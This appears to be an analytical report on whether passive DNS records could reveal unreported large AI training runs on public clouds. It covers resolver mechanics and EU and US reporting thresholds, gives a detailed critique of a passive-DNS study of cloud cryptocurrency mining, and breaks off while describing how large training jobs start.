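# Using passive DNS records to look for unreported AI training on public clouds

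## What DNS records are, and what counts as unreported AI compute

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns internet names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (Khormali, Park and colleagues, 2020) traces its basic design to Paul Mockapetris in the early 1980s. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) notes that almost every activity on the internet starts with a DNS lookup. Lookups leave traces at the servers that handle them. Passive DNS is a stored collection of DNS questions and answers observed in real traffic.

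Security researchers use passive DNS mainly to find the servers behind malicious software. *Miners in the Cloud* (Adeniran and Mohaisen, 2022) used it to link cryptocurrency mining to addresses at 24 cloud and network operators. AI training, like mining, can keep rented machines busy with heavy computation for weeks, so the same records might reveal large AI clusters that someone should have reported to a government but did not. How well they can do this depends on where along a lookup's path they were recorded and on which AI computing the law requires anyone to report.

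### One lookup from a rented machine

Suppose that a customer (the tenant) rents a machine from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business (the provider). A program on that machine needs a file from data.example.org and must first find the address. The machine does not search the DNS itself. It sends the question to a recursive resolver, a server that looks up names for many client machines and keeps the answers for a while. AWS supplies one by default in every tenant's private network, according to AWS's *What is Route 53 VPC Resolver?*

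AWS's *Route 53 VPC Resolver availability and scaling* describes the two parts of that resolver. A small resolver service runs on the physical server that hosts the rented machine and keeps a cache of recent answers. If the cache lacks an answer, the service forwards the question to a fleet of larger resolvers, typically in the same zone of data centres, over a network that tenants cannot reach. Lookups from a tenant's machine to the small service are also private. AWS's *AmazonDNS concepts* states that they "are not visible on the network".

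If the fleet has no stored answer either, the resolver starts at the top of the DNS hierarchy. It sends the question to a root server, which refers it to the servers for .org. One of those refers it to the authoritative server for example.org, which holds the official answer and returns the address. Wicinski notes that resolvers traditionally repeat the full question at every step, so even the root server receives the complete name, and anyone recording the traffic there can see it. Newer resolvers may send each server only the part of the name that it needs.

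The answer then goes back to the program, which connects to the address and downloads its file. The DNS plays no part in the download, so the same single lookup can precede a transfer of one page or a thousand terabytes.

Each answer carries a TTL (time to live), the number of seconds a resolver may reuse it before querying again. The RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, defines the TTL in its DNS glossary as a maximum. A cache operator may shorten it, and some servers ignore very short values, against the standard's advice. AWS may also return an expired answer when the outside name servers fail to respond.

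Caching reduces traffic, but it also destroys most of the information about how many machines looked up a name. Suppose a thousand rented machines, each on its own host, look up the same name once a minute, and the answer has a TTL of five minutes. Together they make 60,000 lookups an hour. If every host caches the answer for the full five minutes, 12,000 queries an hour reach the resolver fleet. If the fleet shared a single cache, the authoritative server would receive only 12 queries an hour, the same number it would receive if one machine made these lookups. A real fleet may have many caches, which would raise the count, but the count would still depend more on the number of caches and the TTL than on the number of machines.

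### Recording below and above the resolver

With ordinary DNS, anyone can look up the address behind a name, but only if they already know the name. Passive DNS removes this limit. The RFC Editor describes it as a way to collect DNS data by storing the responses of name servers, and adds that some systems also store the questions, which reduces privacy. An investigator can search these records to find out when a name first appeared, which address it had two years ago, or which names all pointed to one address.

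These records can contain two addresses that are easy to confuse. The address in the answer belongs to the machine that the name points to, and the other belongs to whoever sent the question. If a record pairs a cloud address with a suspicious name, a cloud machine may have looked the name up, or the name's owner may just host a server in that cloud. A search for hidden computing needs the sender's address, and whether a record contains it depends on the vantage point, the place where the recording happened.

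*A Survey on Malicious Domains Detection through DNS Data Analysis* (Zhauniarovich et al., 2018) divides the vantage points for collecting DNS data into two kinds. A sensor below the resolver, between client machines and their resolver, records each client's address, the name it requested and the time. It also captures queries that the resolver answers from its cache. Wicinski calls the link between client and resolver the best place for an eavesdropper to tap. However, a sensor there normally covers only one organisation's machines, unless the resolver belongs to a large internet provider or serves the general public.

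A sensor above the resolver, either at the authoritative servers or between them and the resolver, can cover many organisations at once, but it misses every query answered from a cache. Its records usually list the resolver's address as the sender's, as *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) also points out. The passive DNS collections open to outside researchers come from sensors in this position and usually hold only aggregated counts and dates.

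A resolver normally hides its clients, but there are exceptions. Some resolvers use an extension called EDNS Client Subnet to include part of the client's address in the query. A tenant may also run a recursive resolver on the rented machine itself, which sends the machine's own address to every authoritative server it queries. AWS's default resolver does hide its clients, because it does not support the extension and it queries outside name servers from public addresses that belong to the resolver fleet. For the lookup of data.example.org above, the authoritative server's log would therefore contain the name, the time and an address of the fleet. An investigator could conclude that some machine using AWS's resolver looked up the name, but could not tell whose machine it was.

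### Mining, training and inference

A mining pool is a service that hands out cryptocurrency-mining work to many machines and splits the reward in proportion to the computing power each contributed. The machines have to contact the pool to get their work, so an investigator can search for published pool names.

In training, an AI model learns from large amounts of data, often text and images from the internet. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Inference is the computation a finished model performs to answer a user's request or write a piece of code. A company may run many copies of one model at the same time for inference. Sastry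 and colleagues use the word "cluster" for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even when its parts are in different places.

The search is for unreported runs, meaning training runs or AI clusters large enough that a rule requires a person or company to report them to an authority, but which nobody reported. DNS records might help show that a large cluster exists, but whether failing to report it is a breach depends on the text of the rule.

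### Who must report what

The most direct reporting duty in force in December 2026 comes from the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities of the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk", once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of it becoming known that it will, so the two weeks can start before training ends. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes an early trigger, the point at which a developer commits resources to the main training run.

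The duty to notify under Article 52 falls on the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. The Act calls this company the "provider" of the model, not to be confused with the cloud provider, which does not have this duty if it only rents out the machines. Developers outside the EU must also notify if they offer the model there.

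The Act's wording about the market leaves a considerable gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include access over the internet, downloads, and even internal use that is essential to a product or service for others. But on a plain reading, a laboratory that trains a model with 3 x 10^25 FLOP as an experiment and then shelves it may have no obligations to the Commission, so a search that found this run might not have found a breach. Companies that build on someone else's model also take on a developer's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

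The obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

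Under Article 52, the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk if it learns of one that it was not notified about, and it must publish a list of models classified as posing systemic risk. A DNS lead could prompt an inquiry but could hardly settle it, because the Commission has to establish facts about a particular model and a DNS lookup doesn't identify one.

Two American states regulate large developers mainly through safety frameworks and incident reports, rather than by requiring notice that a training run has begun. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires them to report critical safety incidents and requires the largest to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. A very large run by a company that has published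 no framework could point to a breach.

The United States briefly had a federal rule much closer to what a DNS search would need. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required reports from developers training above a set amount of compute, 10^26 operations for most models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that the order also required reports from cloud providers hosting clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second, and called for identity checks on foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Writing in April 2026, Ansari rates identity checks on cloud customers as a "near-term" measure, one step behind those governments could deploy immediately, because a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among others.

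An investigator should therefore not assume that a provider has checked who a large tenant is, or has told anybody. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers to report their own compute. None had set up an independent technical way to check that developers disclose the runs they should. DNS records are one possible way to fill part of that gap.

Whether inference counts also depends on whether a rule measures training runs or clusters. The EU threshold counts the compute used to train a model, so a cluster that only runs finished models has no reporting threshold, however big it is. Order 14110 instead measured a cluster's capacity per second. An inference service can still matter under the AI Act, because offering a model to European users is one way of placing it on the market.

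### How large a reportable run is

A simple calculation turns these thresholds into numbers of machines. It rests on one assumption, that each AI chip delivers 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second over the whole run, after all delays and idle time. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs

10^26 / (4 x 10^14) = 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this comes to about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. The other rows below are calculated the same way. The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is the Commission's rough test for whether a model counts as general-purpose. Crossing it creates documentation duties but no duty to notify.

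| Training compute | Chip-days | Chips for a 100-day run | Chips for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2,900 | 29 | 96 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU notification) | 290,000 | 2,900 | 9,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 96,000 |

A chip twice as fast halves every number in the last three columns. DNS lookups come from machines, not individual chips, and a machine for AI training commonly holds eight chips. So a 100-day run at the EU threshold occupies about 360 machines and a run ten times larger occupies about 3,600, as many as plenty of ordinary businesses rent.

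The example also shows a weakness in the old federal cluster rule. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and delivers 40% of that as useful work. The 29,000 chips then have a combined peak of 2.9 x 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the 10^20 at which the order required clusters to be reported. A developer could therefore have completed a 10^26-operation run in 100 days on a cluster too small to report, and only the separate duty to report training runs would have covered it.

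### Four ways to leave a run unreported

The simplest case is a tenant who rents all the chips from one provider, through one account, and never notifies the regulator. A search of public-cloud DNS records fits this case best. Records from below the provider's resolver could link lookups to specific machines, but the provider hardly needs them because its billing system already shows who rented 2,900 chips for 100 days. Ansari lists such billing records among the monitoring tools that are ready to use. DNS evidence would be more useful to an investigator working without the provider's help, but that investigator will usually have records from above the resolver, which don't include the tenant's address.

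A more careful tenant splits the run over several accounts or providers, a form of "compute structuring". The EU duty still applies, because it counts the total compute behind the model, but each provider sees only a fraction that looks harmless. Each provider's records cover only its own customers. Passive DNS collected above the resolvers of several clouds could in principle connect the parts, provided that they all look up some name that few other tenants use.

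Passive DNS is much weaker against a provider that hides its own training run. The provider operates the resolvers as well as the machines, so it can resolve internal names without sending queries outside its network. It also decides whether to keep logs and who sees them. Outsiders can record only the queries that leave the provider's network. If the hidden cluster uses the same resolvers as paying tenants, those queries carry the same source addresses as the tenants' queries.

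A search that starts from a list of the addresses public clouds own excludes private data centres. A passive DNS collection may well contain lookups from a private data centre, but to pick them out the investigator would have to know which addresses it uses, and so would already have found it by other means. Physical signs are better leads for these sites. Sastry and colleagues point out that AI computing on this scale often takes thousands of specialised chips in one large building and a great deal of electricity.

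## How the mining-pool study worked and what its numbers show

In October 2022, Adeniran and Mohaisen tried to measure cryptocurrency mining on public clouds without help from the cloud providers. They searched passive DNS records for links between mining pools' domain names and cloud providers' IP addresses, and counted 3,043 cloud addresses at 24 operators. Someone looking for unreported AI training could repeat the search with other domain names. Whether that would work depends on what the 3,043 addresses were. Some may have been rented machines that mined, but many may have been DNS resolvers forwarding other users' queries.

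### From pool names to cloud addresses

Adeniran and Mohaisen copied the pool names by hand from Stelareum, a website that publicly lists mining pools. They got the cloud addresses from Digital Envoy, a company that sells data on who holds which blocks of internet addresses. They used the ranges of "some top public cloud providers" but did not name the providers.

The researchers then checked both lists against a passive DNS collection. They treated a match as a sign that traffic had passed between a cloud machine and the pool, in either direction. But passive DNS captures only lookups of the pool's name, not traffic between the two.

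Each match consisted of a pool's name, the pool's address and a block of cloud addresses. The authors converted the blocks into operators' names and added a country for each. The raw results ran to thousands of lines because the same pair could appear many times. The authors sorted the results in descending order and removed those with the fewest responses, but they give no cut-off. The smallest operator left in their table has 24 addresses. Operators with fewer may have been removed at this step, in which case the number of operators depends on the cut-off.

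Finally, they checked the cloud addresses with VirusTotal to see whether criminals might be behind some of the mining. VirusTotal is a website that collects many security companies' verdicts on files, names and addresses. Criminals have a good reason to mine on hijacked cloud accounts, since the account's owner pays for the machines. Adeniran and Mohaisen cite a 2021 news report that 86% of hijacked Google Cloud accounts were used for mining.

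### The published results

Amazon had 738 of the 3,043 addresses and Google 737, together 48%. The other 22 operators shared the rest, and none had more than 188. Operators in the United States held 57% of the addresses and Russian operators 11%. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, did not appear, although the authors rank it second in the market. They speculate that strict abuse rules may have kept miners away.

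VirusTotal had a warning on file for addresses at only five of the 24 operators:

| Operator | Addresses | Flagged by VirusTotal | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 738 | 256 | 34.69% |
| Google | 737 | 220 | 29.85% |
| KORNET (South Korea) | 188 | 2 | 1.06% |
| Cloudflare | 175 | 77 | 44% |
| CL-KARELIA (Russia) | 155 or 161 | 10 | 6.21% |
| 19 others | about 1,050 | 0 | 0% |

The study has no baseline for judging whether 34.69% is an unusually high share of Amazon addresses to draw warnings, because Adeniran and Mohaisen did not scan a random sample of Amazon addresses that had no link to mining. Cloud providers also pass addresses from one tenant to the next, so a warning may concern a tenant who left long before the pool lookup or arrived long after it. At Cloudflare, which delivers websites on behalf of their owners, a great many sites can share one address, and one bad site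 among them can be enough to trigger a warning. Adeniran and Mohaisen call the scan inconclusive and do not infer intent from it.

Only two pool domains on the list produced matches, sandpool.org and miningethereum.net. One matching name, etp.sandpool.org, belonged to a pool for the cryptocurrency Metaverse ETP. The paper concludes from this that the pools in its data mostly mine "Metaverse currencies", and that cryptocurrency use has shifted. But names containing "etp" account for only 35% of the associations between pool names and cloud addresses, and two pools are far too few to show a trend across cryptocurrency.

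### Tables that do not add up

The paper breaks its results down by operator and by the name looked up. The two breakdowns should agree but don't. The table below combines the counts for each name with the paper's totals for each operator.

| Name looked up | All operators | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| sandpool.org | 1,470 | 186 | 357 |
| etp.sandpool.org | 1,205 | 307 | 213 |
| eu.miningethereum.net | 351 | 104 | 5 |
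| miningethereum.net | 348 | 106 | 9 |
| www.miningethereum.net | 73 | 19 | 3 |
| www.sandpool.org | 55 | 7 | 9 |
| ru.etp.sandpool.org | 26 | 5 | 6 |
| dev.sandpool.org | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| **Actual sum of the rows** | **3,548** | **737** | **607** |
| **Total in the operator table** | **3,043** | **737** | **738** |

The printed total for the first column is 3,043, which is 505 less than the sum of its rows. Double counting could explain the gap, because an address that looked up two names would count once in the operator table and twice in this one. The cleaning step may instead have removed small operators from one table but left their addresses in the other. Google's figures favour the second explanation, because its rows add up to exactly its total of 737. Double counting would be consistent with this only if no Google address had looked up two names on the list, such as sandpool.org and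 www.sandpool.org.

Neither explanation works for Amazon. Every Amazon address in the study must have matched at least one of the eight names, so the rows should add up to 738 or more. They add up to 607, so at least one of the Amazon figures is wrong. The mistake affects the study's best-known result. Amazon and Google together have 48% of the associations according to the operator table's figures, but 38% (1,344 of 3,548) according to the figures by name.

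It also explains an odd passage in the paper's discussion, where Adeniran and Mohaisen write that Google had more associations than Amazon and suggest cost as a reason. Google does have more in one set of figures, 737 to Amazon's 607, but in the operator table Amazon leads by one address.

The paper also has some smaller errors that change little. The text counts the 26 associations of ru.etp.sandpool.org under miningethereum.net instead of sandpool.org, so it gives 2,750 associations for sandpool.org and 798 for miningethereum.net. The correct figures are 2,776 and 772. The conclusion mentions three operators with more than 30% of their addresses flagged, but only Amazon and Cloudflare exceed 30%.

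The errors persisted after the first version. In December 2022 the study appeared at a conference on computational data and social networks as *Measuring Cryptocurrency Mining in Public Cloud Services* (Adeniran and Mohaisen, 2022). The new abstract is slightly reworded but gives the same headline figures: 24 providers, 48% for Amazon and Google, and about 35% and 30% of their addresses flagged. *Analyzing Cryptojacking and Security Issues in Cryptocurrency and Metaverse* (Adeniran, 2024), a dissertation proposal, reprints the study under its conference title, with the same wrong totals in the tables.

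The proposal adds four research questions, the first of which is whether DNS traces can track mining at all. It also makes a stronger claim than the original. Adeniran reports "evidence of illegal use" of cloud computing in the introduction, but still calls the VirusTotal results inconclusive in the reprinted chapter. Elsewhere, Adeniran describes the result as public clouds hosting pools, which is different from miners renting cloud machines.

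### Telecoms companies among the clouds

Several of the 24 entries listed as cloud providers are mainly telecoms companies. KORNET, third on the list, is Korea Telecom's internet service, and Kazakhtelecom is Kazakhstan's national operator. The entry UK-NTLI-990527 looks like a registry's label for a block of addresses that NTL, a British cable company, received in May 1999. Cloudflare appears twice, the second time under a European label, so the list covers fewer than 24 companies.

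An address at a telecoms company may belong to a household, an office, a rented server or the company's own resolver, and the operator's name alone is not enough to tell which. A miner at home in Seoul, for example, would not be evidence of cloud mining. A search for AI clusters using the same address list would have the same problem. The presence of these companies is also a clue to how the data was produced, because telecoms companies run resolvers for millions of subscribers.

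### Where the DNS records came from

Adeniran and Mohaisen say their passive DNS data came from the dataset used in *IoTFinder*, a study by Perdisci, Papastergiou and colleagues that identified household devices by the domain names they looked up. Omar Alrawi of Georgia Tech, a co-author of *IoTFinder*, supplied the data. But *IoTFinder* used several datasets. Its main passive DNS collection came from a large US internet provider, which recorded lookups at its local resolvers from 2 August to 22 September 2019. More than 40 million devices used those resolvers.

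This collection is a poor match for the mining results. Machines at Amazon normally use Amazon's resolver, and KORNET subscribers normally use KORNET's, so neither would have much reason to query a resolver that an American internet provider runs for its subscribers. Yet the mining study has addresses from 15 countries, and 43% of the addresses are outside the United States.

Perdisci and colleagues also describe the traces as anonymised. If the provider had replaced its customers' addresses with codes, nobody could have compared them with a list of cloud address ranges. The paper's other large source of lookups, a US university campus network, would not help either, because its sensor recorded the university's own machines.

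Adeniran and Mohaisen may therefore have searched a different, broader collection from the same research group and cited *IoTFinder* as the nearest publication. Or they may have used the American provider's records and matched the addresses in the DNS answers, which a sensor at any resolver in the world would record. The second possibility would explain some of the Cloudflare addresses, because they found that Cloudflare hosted both pools.

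It would not easily explain the rest, because two modest mining pools are unlikely to have needed servers at more than 700 Amazon addresses, 700 Google addresses and telecoms companies from Brazil to Kazakhstan. The paper also defines the size of a pool as the number of cloud addresses "issuing queries", so it treats those addresses as the senders'.

The paper also doesn't give the period its records cover. If they do come from the 2019 collection, they describe mining three years before the study was published. In either case, the reader can't tell whether an address looked up a pool once or every few minutes for a month. This difference is essential when looking for AI training, because a reportable run lasts for weeks and a single lookup, which takes a fraction of a second, can't show activity of that length.

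### Miners or resolvers?

If the cloud addresses did send the queries and a sensor above the resolvers recorded them, many of the addresses would belong to resolvers, because tenants on default settings reach outside name servers only through their cloud's resolver. This is an inference that Adeniran and Mohaisen do not consider. For example, the resolver that AWS supplies to its tenants has addresses in Amazon's address space, so a search for Amazon's addresses would match it.

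Google's case is more extreme because it also runs Google Public DNS, a free resolver that anyone can use. If a hobbyist in Brazil mines on a home computer that uses Google's resolver, the pool's authoritative server receives the query from a Google address. Matching that address against a list of Google's addresses would then count the hobbyist as a Google cloud miner.

Measurements of ordinary DNS traffic show how common such addresses are. Moura, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Clouding up the Internet*, recorded queries at authoritative servers for the Dutch domain .nl and the New Zealand domain .nz. Moura works at SIDN Labs, the research group of the organisation that runs .nl. In one week of April 2020 they counted these sending addresses:

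| Operator | Addresses querying .nl | Addresses querying .nz | Addresses in the mining study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 38,317 | 34,645 | 738 |
| Google | 23,943 | 21,230 | 737 |
| Microsoft | 14,494 | 10,206 | 0 |

Looking up a Dutch domain name isn't suspicious, and tens of thousands of cloud addresses did it within a week. So 738 Amazon addresses could have looked up a mining pool's domain name without many of them being used for mining.

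For Google, Moura and colleagues could separate the public resolver's queries from the rest. At .nl, the resolver used 3,750 of Google's 23,943 addresses but sent 86.5% of Google's queries, about 420,000 per address in a week. Google's other addresses sent about 12,000 each. At .nz, the resolver sent 88.4% of Google's queries. If lookups of pool names were divided in the same way, nearly nine out of ten from Google's network would have come from the public resolver, and most of the Google addresses in the mining study would probably belong to it.

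The figures for the Ethereum pool fit this reading. The three names under miningethereum.net matched 229 Google addresses and only 17 at Amazon. If these were rented machines, the pool's miners avoided Amazon almost completely, even though it had the larger cloud. The gap is less surprising if the addresses were resolvers, because many people mined Ethereum at home on graphics cards, and some of them would have used Google's public resolver. Amazon had no public resolver in 2020, according to Moura and colleagues. But prices or free trial credits could also have drawn cloud miners to Google, so the gap is only suggestive.

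Azure's absence is harder to explain. Microsoft's network sent queries to .nl from 14,494 addresses, about 60% of Google's number. If the mining study had counted resolvers in similar proportions, it should have found around 450 at Microsoft. The study's list may have lacked Microsoft's address ranges, or the sensors may have missed its traffic. If many of the addresses found at other clouds were resolvers, Azure's abuse rules would be a weak explanation, because innocent tenants, web crawlers and security scanners also look up pool names. Without knowing which ranges the study searched, we can infer little about mining on Azure from the lack of Azure addresses.

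Some addresses in the mining study may have belonged to particular rented machines after all, because tenants who run their own recursive resolver appear under their own addresses. Moura and colleagues call every sending address a resolver, so their 38,317 Amazon addresses include tenants of this kind. The mining study's collection may also have stored the partial client addresses that some resolvers attach to their queries. Such data takes the form of address blocks, as the study's output did. But it would have been unusually good data, and the paper would probably have mentioned it.

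On balance, the evidence best fits a mixture with a large share of resolvers, particularly for Google and Cloudflare. Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, another large public resolver, and is not known for renting out machines that could be used for mining.

### How to check for resolvers

Operators publish some of the information needed to test this reading. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the address ranges that its public resolver may use to query authoritative servers, and Google updates the list every week. Some of these queries come from the same locations as the machines Google rents out, so location alone does not show whether an address belongs to the resolver or to a rented machine.

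Since June 2021, AWS has marked its resolver ranges with a separate code, ROUTE53_RESOLVER, but the general AMAZON list also includes them. An investigator who downloads all Amazon addresses gets the resolvers along with the tenants' machines and has to filter the resolvers out.

Cloudflare makes the separation harder. Its *FAQ* refers anyone trying to identify queries from 1.1.1.1 to the company's general address list, which also covers its other services. Cloudflare does not pass any part of the client's address to authoritative servers, except for one debugging domain, so a match at Cloudflare gives almost no information about who made the query.

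These lists make it simple to test the 3,043 addresses by removing those inside the resolver ranges published at the time of the recording and looking at what remains. Outsiders cannot run this test because the paper does not print the addresses. The test would also be incomplete for records from 2019, because AWS introduced its resolver code two years later.

Any search for AI clusters should start with the same filter, which would remove the most common source of confusion. Its major drawback is that it also discards the lookups of every tenant who uses the cloud's default resolver. The remaining addresses belong mostly to machines with their own DNS setup.

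### Looking up a pool is not mining

Even a lookup from a rented machine would not prove that the machine mined. Adeniran and Mohaisen had no payload data, meaning none of the traffic that followed the lookup, and they concede that they cannot tell "whether mining is taking place if at all".

Another reason for caution is that four of the eight names in their table are the plain domains sandpool.org and miningethereum.net and their "www" versions. These four names account for 1,946 of the 3,548 associations, or 55%. Mining software may look up a plain domain, but so do people opening the pool's website, search engines indexing it and security companies scanning it. Search engines and scanners often run on cloud machines. Perdisci and colleagues had already warned that a rule based on any single name produces many false positives, and gave the example of a device that looks up its manufacturer's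 public website.

The mining-pool study also uses Censys, a search engine that scans the internet for connected devices, to connect pools with clouds. It reports that searches for the ten largest pools showed more "traffic" at Alibaba's cloud for Chinese pools and at Amazon's for others. Scans of this kind find servers that accept connections, so they can show where a pool keeps its servers but not where its miners are.

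### Why the count is not a lower bound

The estimate could be too high or too low. Adeniran and Mohaisen call it a lower bound because it misses miners who hide their connection to a pool, but it also counts resolver addresses that don't belong to miners.

Suppose a cloud's resolvers send their queries from 200 addresses, picking one at random each time. A single rented machine looks up a pool's name every five minutes, and the answer's TTL is shorter than that. In 30 days the machine makes 8,640 lookups, enough for practically all 200 addresses to appear in the records, so the study would count 200 miners instead of one. It would also count 200 if a thousand machines on the same cloud did the same. If all the lookups came from home miners through a public resolver, the correct number of cloud miners would be zero.

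Address counts would also fail to show the size of an AI cluster. A 100-day training run at the EU threshold would use roughly 360 machines, which would leave the same 200 addresses as one machine with the same pattern of DNS queries. The number of addresses reflects the size of the resolver fleet, so it sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the size of the cluster.

### No match, or no data?

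Adeniran and Mohaisen explain the missing pools in two incompatible ways. In their results, they take the absence of records to mean an absence of miners, writing that the other pools on their list "did not have any association with public clouds". Later they look up ten large pools on VirusTotal, which keeps its own passive DNS collection, and find almost no records for them. They then treat the absence as a gap in the data and call it "not surprising" that these pools were missing from their own search.

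The second explanation is more convincing. *CryptoCatch* (2026), a study of how to detect mining pools, found that the ten largest pools for each cryptocurrency it examined together had over 92% of the computing power. Miners on public clouds may well prefer different pools from other miners, but it would be strange if they used two modest pools and none of the big ones. The absence of large Bitcoin pools is less surprising, since Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that the large clouds do not rent out. But some of the largest pools also served coins that could be mined with ordinary graphics chips, and those pools are missing too.

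However, the VirusTotal check is weak evidence of a gap, because VirusTotal's collection is separate from the one used in the study, and a name could be missing from one but present in the other. The check also contains mistakes. According to the text, none of the ten pools had a passive DNS record, but the table shows one for pool.btc.com. The table also lists AntPool twice, so it covers only nine pools.

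A direct test would have been to search the original collection for the missing pools' names without restricting the results to cloud addresses. Miners all over the world look up the name of a pool like F2Pool every day. If the collection contained no lookups of that name, it had a gap, and the lack of cloud matches was not evidence about cloud mining. If it contained thousands of lookups from elsewhere and none from a cloud, that would have been some evidence that cloud machines were not using the pool. An investigator who finds no matches for AI training should run this test before reporting that a cloud has none.

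## Choosing what to look for: the names that miners and training clusters look up

A name makes a good indicator of hidden computing if the machines doing the work must look it up and few other machines do. The names of mining pools nearly meet both conditions. The names that a training cluster looks up mostly do not, because the cluster can do nearly all its work without outside contact and ordinary programmers use the same outside services.

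### What a miner sends to its pool

Miners compete to guess a number. Their software combines each guess with a batch of transactions, runs the result through a scrambling function and checks whether the output meets a target. The first miner to succeed earns new coins. Veselý and Žádník explain in *How to Detect Cryptocurrency Miners?* that miners join pools because a lone miner has little chance of winning.

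Many pools hand out work through a protocol called Stratum, which replaced an older one in late 2012, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Stratum mining protocol*. A session runs as follows:

1. The mining software looks up the pool's name, such as stratum.slushpool.com, and connects to the address in the answer.
2. It logs in with a username, or with the cryptocurrency address to which the pool should send payments.
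3. The pool's server sends a work package, which contains the data to scramble and the target.
4. The software tries numbers until one meets the target and submits it. The server checks the result, credits the account and sends more work.

The last two steps repeat for as long as the mining goes on. A miner that loses contact with the pool soon works on outdated data and earns nothing for results it cannot submit. The traffic is tiny. Veselý and Žádník found that most packets were 40 to 120 bytes and that connections often lasted several hours. An Ethereum proposal for a leaner version of the protocol estimates that a pool with 50,000 connected miners sends out about 1.88 terabytes of work messages a month, or about 38 megabytes per miner.

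DNS records capture only the first step, the name lookup. A connection can last for hours, and the software has to look up the name again only when it reconnects. A miner in constant contact with its pool may therefore produce just a few lookups a day.

Those few lookups are still informative because a pool's operator has to publish the names of its mining servers so that miners can join. Many of these names contain the currency or the region, as in eth-us2.dwarfpool.com. People who only want to read about a pool visit its main website and have no reason to look up such a name. Adeniran and Mohaisen could have avoided many doubtful matches by searching only for mining servers' names and not for plain domains such as sandpool.org.

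Names are also better indicators than numerical addresses or port numbers (the numbers that direct traffic to a particular program on a machine). Pools that rent cloud servers change addresses often, and many pools use the port numbers of web and email traffic to get through firewalls.

An investigator can test whether a name belongs to a mining pool by connecting to the server, posing as a miner and requesting work. Veselý and Žádník built a public catalogue of mining servers and check each entry this way, confirming it if the server returns a valid work package. They use the same probe to correct a traffic classifier that wrongly flagged 2.6% of ordinary connections as mining. The catalogue misses private pools because they do not publish their servers' names. One such pool, run by the hardware company Bitfury, has about 3% of Bitcoin's computing power.

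### Alerts that cloud customers can already get

The large clouds already offer their customers alerts based on this indicator. GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, checks DNS logs and raises a high-severity alert when a rented machine looks up a name associated with cryptocurrency. The alert identifies the machine, which Adeniran and Mohaisen could not do from outside the cloud. AWS advises customers who mine on purpose to suppress the alert for those machines.

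Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* describes a similar alert, which works only if the customer has turned on DNS logging. Microsoft also has one, and says in its description that the mining may be legitimate.

GuardDuty also lets customers upload their own list of names and alerts them whenever one of their machines looks up a name on it, so the technology for watching AI-related names exists, at least within one customer's account. Customers can interpret these lookups more easily than a regulator can, because they know what is normal in their own account and the regulator does not. A company that does not mine, for example, can treat any lookup of a mining pool as a sign of an intruder.

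Even for mining, Datadog, which sells security and monitoring software, has stopped relying on the lookup alone. It had a rule that identified a program as a miner if it looked up a pool's name. A notice dated 15 May 2026 in Datadog's *DNS lookup for cryptocurrency mining pool* retires that rule in favour of a "higher-fidelity" one. The new rule, described in *Cryptomining attack chain detected*, triggers an alert only if a machine contacts a pool and also shows signs of running mining software, such as a payment address in a program's start-up command. Someone with only DNS records cannot check for those signs.

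DNS data has worked best against mining software that criminals install on other people's machines. APNIC's *Skidmap and malicious DNS data mining* (2021) describes how 360Netlab, a Chinese security team, started blocking names used by one such program in May 2019, about four months before another company reported on it. The team later found that infected machines were looking up a name that nobody had registered. It registered the name, and the machines began to connect to its server. On 13 November 2020 it counted 689 client addresses, 64% of them on the clouds of Alibaba and Tencent.

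Those 689 addresses are much better evidence than the 3,043 in the mining-pool study, because they come from machines that connected to the team's server. A resolver that only forwarded a lookup would not be among them. But the method depended on a name that no honest user had any reason to look up, and a normal training job doesn't look up any such name.

### What a training job fetches when it starts

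*BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) measured how large training jobs start at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. One of the largest jobs used 11,520 chips in 1,440 machines, about four times as many chips as a 100-day run at the EU threshold would need under the earlier assumption. The paper timed the startup stages and did not count DNS lookups, but its description shows where lookups can occur. ByteDance ran these jobs on its own systems, so a tenant on a public cloud may depend more on outside services.

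Each machine first loads a container image, a bundle of system files and programs. ByteDance's images are 25 to 40 gigabytes. If all 1,440 machines downloaded a complete 30-gigabyte image, they would transfer 43 terabytes, but ByteDance's machines load only the parts needed at first and can copy data from one another.

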